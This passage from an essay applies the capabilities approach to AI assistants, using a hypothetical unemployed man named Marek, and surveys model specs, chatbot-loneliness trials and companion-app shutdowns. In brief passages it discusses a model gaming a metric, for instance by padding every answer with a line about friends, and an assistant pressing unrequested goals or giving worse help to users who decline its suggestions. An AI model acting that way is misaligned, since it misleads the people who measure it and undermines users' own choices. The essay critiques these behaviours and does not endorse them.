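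The same version barred the assistant from adopting goals beyond those that follow from its instructions, so an assistant that decided for itself to maximize Marek's affiliation would have broken that rule. But OpenAI let it appeal to goals the user had already stated. In another example, a user asks for a resignation letter because he is quitting the next day. The recommended reply first reminds him that he had said he was saving for a home and wanted a stable income. OpenAI classed writing the letter without this reminder as a violation.

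In effect, these instructions had OpenAI guarding against isolation more firmly than it promoted the rest of a good life. No user or developer could override the rule against undermining relationships, whereas the advice to mention a user's long-term goals was a default that context could displace.

OpenAI is more directive with teenagers. In December 2025, it added principles for users under 18 that commit it to encouraging offline relationships and trusted sources of help. Nussbaum makes a similar exception for children.

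Anthropic, the developer of Claude, takes a related approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Claude should give emotional support to people who seek it, and encourage them to have other sources too. Anthropic describes flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as "corrosive", but in the ordinary sense of the word rather than Wolff and de-Shalit's.

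Marek would probably endorse relying on an assistant for cover letters. It is harder to say whether he would endorse talking to it every night instead of ringing a colleague, and his answer might differ between March and June. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new Model Spec applies here. He thinks many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

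### Capabilities and flourishing as aims

Ratti and Graves want to judge AI tools by their effects on the central capabilities on Nussbaum's list. In their view, a tool is ethically controversial if it worsens one of these capabilities. They tell designers and auditors to look at "conversion factors", the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether a resource expands what someone can actually do. A bicycle greatly expands what people can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but may not in a desert. Whether Marek's list of vacancies helps him likewise depends on the bus fare, his confidence on the telephone and whether employers will consider a man who has been out of work for eight months, so an assistant should ask about these things whichever target it has.

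*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other institutions, proposes the more ambitious aim of building AI that actively supports flourishing as well as avoiding harm. It argues that most work on AI alignment focuses on preventing harm, and that a system can avoid harm and still do people little good, much as a person can be free of mental illness without living well. In the research the paper draws on, flourishing includes health, meaning, character and close relationships.

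One proposed answer to the danger of paternalism is to distinguish consented guidance from technocratic imposition. In consented guidance, a user authorizes a system to help him act on his own higher-order goals, whereas in technocratic imposition, somebody else defines or enforces those goals. So if a user asks the assistant to keep him from isolating himself, it may remind him about a club on Thursday, but if he hasn't asked, it should be slower to do so.

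Neither paper names fertile functionings as the aim for AI. Ratti and Graves ask whether a tool damages a central capability, but they don't rank capabilities by their effects on one another. Laukkonen and colleagues treat flourishing as a set of goods with trade-offs between them, and leave open which one an assistant should help with first. Anyone who wants AI to promote functionings that improve others has to borrow the argument from Wolff and de-Shalit, who were writing about governments with budgets and elections.

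### What chatbots do to people's company

Marek could also get company from the assistant itself. If talking to a chatbot gave people the benefits of affiliation, the generative answer would be easy to deliver at any hour.

The best-known test is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomized trial by Cathy Mengying Fang, Auren Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. It assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by typing, talking to a neutral voice or talking to an expressive one. Within each group, the researchers asked some people to discuss personal matters, some to discuss impersonal ones and some to discuss whatever they liked.

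Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less with other people. The differences between the nine groups were small and mixed. The voices seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned to personal conversations became a little lonelier than those who talked freely, but tended to depend less on the chatbot emotionally.

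The results for amount of use were more consistent. In every version, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so people may have talked to it more because they were already lonely. Every group also used a chatbot, so the average fall in loneliness could have happened anyway, as the recovery in the Canadian housing trial did. Whether Marek's long evening conversations cause isolation or result from it, they give his assistant a reason to ask how he is doing.

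Other trials did include a comparison group. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks, and found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. In December 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues reported trials with 3,532 people in which they adjusted a model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, but a month of use did not discernibly improve psychological or social health.

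In a trial published in 2026 by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, nearly 300 first-year university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot, or writing a short journal. The students who texted another student became less lonely, while the chatbot did no better than the journal.

Chatbots seem to help in the short run. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot immediately reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, largely because they felt heard. That relief is worth having on a bad evening. But these trials provide almost no evidence that chatbot company is fertile. None of them shows that it leads to more human company, and they did not test whether it helps people find work, manage money or stay healthy. They were also short, and most participants were less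 isolated than Marek.

### Support that a company can withdraw

Even if a chatbot were as good as a colleague, Marek would have its company only for as long as its owner chose to provide it. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, was once worth more than $1 billion. Futurism reported that it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval.

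The company says the service will keep running, so many adult users may notice no change. But for nearly two months they couldn't know whether they would lose their companions. Wolff and de-Shalit would count that as a harm in itself, like the worry of a tenant who may lose her home. Adult users' data will pass to the buyer, and TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general were trying to block a sale of users' chats. The company will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18, who will lose whatever support they had found there.

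Healthy companies also withdraw products. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, a model many people had grown attached to, from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists a notice period of 30 days for GPT-4.5, about the same as for the tenant whose landlord can evict her at a month's notice, and 90 days for o3. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March, it continued existing conversations with newer models, so people kept the record of what they had said but were now talking to a different model.

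Such changes upset some users. In 2023 the makers of the companion app Replika removed its erotic role play. De Freitas and colleagues found that many users felt their companion had become someone else and mourned the loss. Part of their evidence comes from online posts, which overrepresent people upset enough to write. Jaime Banks surveyed 58 users of the companion app Soulmate as it was closing down. Their reactions ranged from indifference to grief, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another service.

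By the standard Nussbaum applied to Vasanti's loans, a chatbot's companionship is like her brothers' money, because its owner can withdraw it at will. Marek's friends may move away or die, but they are unlikely to all disappear on the same day, whereas one decision by a company can take a companion away from millions of people at once. Someone who runs an openly released model on his own computer is more secure, because nobody else can switch it off, but he needs the equipment and the skill.

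An assistant can also help Marek get things that do not depend on it. If the service closed, he would still have a repayment plan he had agreed with his creditors, a colleague he had started seeing again and a CV saved on his own computer, but he would lose the evening conversations. This is a good reason to prefer help that lasts, even if none of these things turns out to be fertile.

### The arguments over generative targets

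Supporters of a generative target can point out that Marek has little attention to spare. He may act on only two suggestions this month, so which two he hears matters a great deal. A list of forty options leaves him to choose while tired. An assistant that only writes applications has in practice chosen for him, by treating his first request as the best use of his time. The assistant is also well placed to see how his problems connect, because the benefits office knows about his job and the bank knows about his debt, but he has told the assistant about both, and about the cashiers.

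The main objection is that the evidence is too thin to choose the two suggestions well. Wolff and de-Shalit concluded that people know very little about fertile functionings, and later research has done little to change that. Effects also vary with circumstances. In American counties, upward mobility is associated with friendships across class lines but hardly at all with close-knit friendships, so advice to join a local group might lift Marek's spirits a lot without raising his income. An assistant that presented these two benefits as equally likely would mislead him.

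Supporters can answer that doing what Marek asks also relies on a guess, that he needs more applications. That is true, but the guess is Marek's, and he knows his own life. The assistant should override it only when it has better grounds than he does, and at present it rarely has them.

A mistake does more harm when it reaches more people. More than one billion people use AI systems each month, according to Laukkonen and colleagues. A social worker with a mistaken theory misleads only her own clients, and a colleague with a different theory may notice that his clients are doing better. An AI model gives similar advice to all its users. Suppose a million users are in Marek's position and a suggestion is right for 80 per cent of them (both figures are invented). The other 200,000 all get the same bad advice, and nobody can compare them with a group that was advised differently.

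Good advice may also stop working when everyone gets it, like the extra degrees in the town with twenty good jobs. If an assistant tells a million jobseekers to write to their former colleagues, their inboxes fill up and the same jobs go to whoever writes best. Help with debt doesn't have this problem, because one person's repayment plan doesn't undo another's.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI favours AI that more people can access, understand and help shape over AI whose control is concentrated. A company that shares this aim could let users choose what the assistant promotes, as Laukkonen and colleagues would. Marek might switch on a setting that lets the assistant raise longer-term matters. But people in his position may be the least likely to look for it. Wolff and de-Shalit describe people who have stopped planning altogether because of uncertainty, and a setting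 for long-term guidance would mostly attract those who already plan.

A company also has to measure success, and it can choose a bad measure. If it rewards a model when users report feeling connected, the easiest way to raise the score is to make the model better company, and the score would improve even if Marek still saw nobody. Ratti and Graves observe that technology can change what people take a capability to be, as social media has done with personal relationships. If users come to count the assistant as a friend, a survey that asks how many friends they have will count this as a success. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) describes a similar risk in trying to build ethical commitments into systems, because the result depends on whether the chosen metric reflects the commitment.

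Measures of the model's own behaviour avoid this problem, but they don't show what users do afterwards. In October 2025, OpenAI published an addendum to its GPT-5 system card with new tests of how the model handles emotional reliance. The Decoder reports that the share of replies on emotional dependency that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 50 to 97 per cent. This is a real improvement in what the model writes, but a model could score well by adding a line about friends and family to every answer, even if no one then rang a friend.

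### Guarding first, then offering

An assistant can follow a rule that lies between doing as asked and pursuing a generative target. It first avoids causing or deepening corrosive disadvantages, then offers supports that may be fertile, without pressing them. The evidence supports this order, because researchers know more about what spreads harm than about what spreads benefit. Avoiding harm is also easier to agree on. Laukkonen and colleagues want to go further, but they accept that avoiding harm is easier to measure and to justify whatever people's values are.

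For Marek, guarding would mean that the assistant explains the monthly cost of a new loan, then helps him apply if he still wants to. It would not flatter him into longer conversations, encourage him to drop his remaining friends or present itself as a substitute for them. Anthropic already has a safeguard of this kind for the most serious cases. A small model scans Claude.ai conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts so that the service can direct people to support.

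Applying the rule still requires evidence about which disadvantages are corrosive, because removing an obvious candidate can help very little. Cancelling old medical bills, for example, did almost nothing for people's health or mood. So the assistant should worry more about the 180 that leaves Marek's account every month than about a bill that a collector has stopped chasing. Guarding against corrosive disadvantages can also become paternalistic. Refusing to discuss loans might push him towards a worse lender, and repeating a warning he has already heard three times is nagging.

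Offering help without pressing it takes some skill. An assistant that remarks on Marek's loneliness may humiliate him, much as a test of loneliness would humiliate the widower. It could instead ask whether anyone from the warehouse has heard of openings, which fits his request and which he can answer without admitting that he is lonely. If he says he would rather not contact them, the assistant should drop the subject and write the applications just as well.

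The assistant will also often be wrong about who is lonely. Suppose it watches for signs of loneliness in the conversations of 600 users, 100 of whom are lonely. It detects 80 of them and wrongly flags 50 of the other 500. Of the 130 people it flags, 50 are not lonely, and these invented figures are generous to the assistant's accuracy. Some of the 50 will be like the widower who prefers his garden. One tactful question would do them little harm, but a campaign to get them out of the house would be an intrusion.

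The rule gives up some benefits, since some users would surely have been glad, years later, that somebody had insisted. A friend can insist because he knows the person, sees what happens and has to live with the result. An assistant that forgets the conversation, or that its owner may replace next month, has a much weaker claim to insist.

### Checks that would reveal failure

A company that follows any of these rules should decide beforehand what would show that it is failing. Suppose a survey finds that, after six months with an assistant, users like Marek have on average 30 options for work, training and leisure, up from 12, but spend three hours a week with other people, down from five (invented figures). A company that counted only options would consider this a success. It would notice the lost time with people only if the survey had also asked about it, in words that exclude time with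 the assistant. The company should also look at heavy users separately, because an overall average can hide a group that is doing badly.

The answers need to come from outside the conversations. Transcripts show only what Marek tells the assistant, and he may say he is fine in order to end the discussion. Better evidence would be whether he has work, whether his debt is falling and whom he has seen in the past week. The company would need his consent to ask about these. It would also need a comparison group, since people often turn to an assistant at a low point and would recover somewhat without it.

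The company should also find out what happens when the service stops. Suppose that users score 6 points better than the comparison group on a loneliness scale, and the company then pauses the service for two months for a randomly chosen half of those who agree in advance. If that half is still 5 points ahead at the end, most of the gain has lasted without the service. If it is only 1 point ahead, five-sixths of the gain depended on the service. That gain can still be valuable, just as glasses are useful even though they only work while worn. But the company would then know that people can't easily do without the service, and it would owe them more than fifteen days' notice.

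Finally, the company can compare the help users get after accepting the assistant's suggestions with the help they get after declining them. The quality of this help is easier to judge than the effect on users' later lives, since those who decline may do worse for unrelated reasons. If Marek declines to contact his colleagues and the assistant then writes him shorter cover letters, or adds another reminder about friends, the suggestion was not really optional, because he gets worse help for refusing it.
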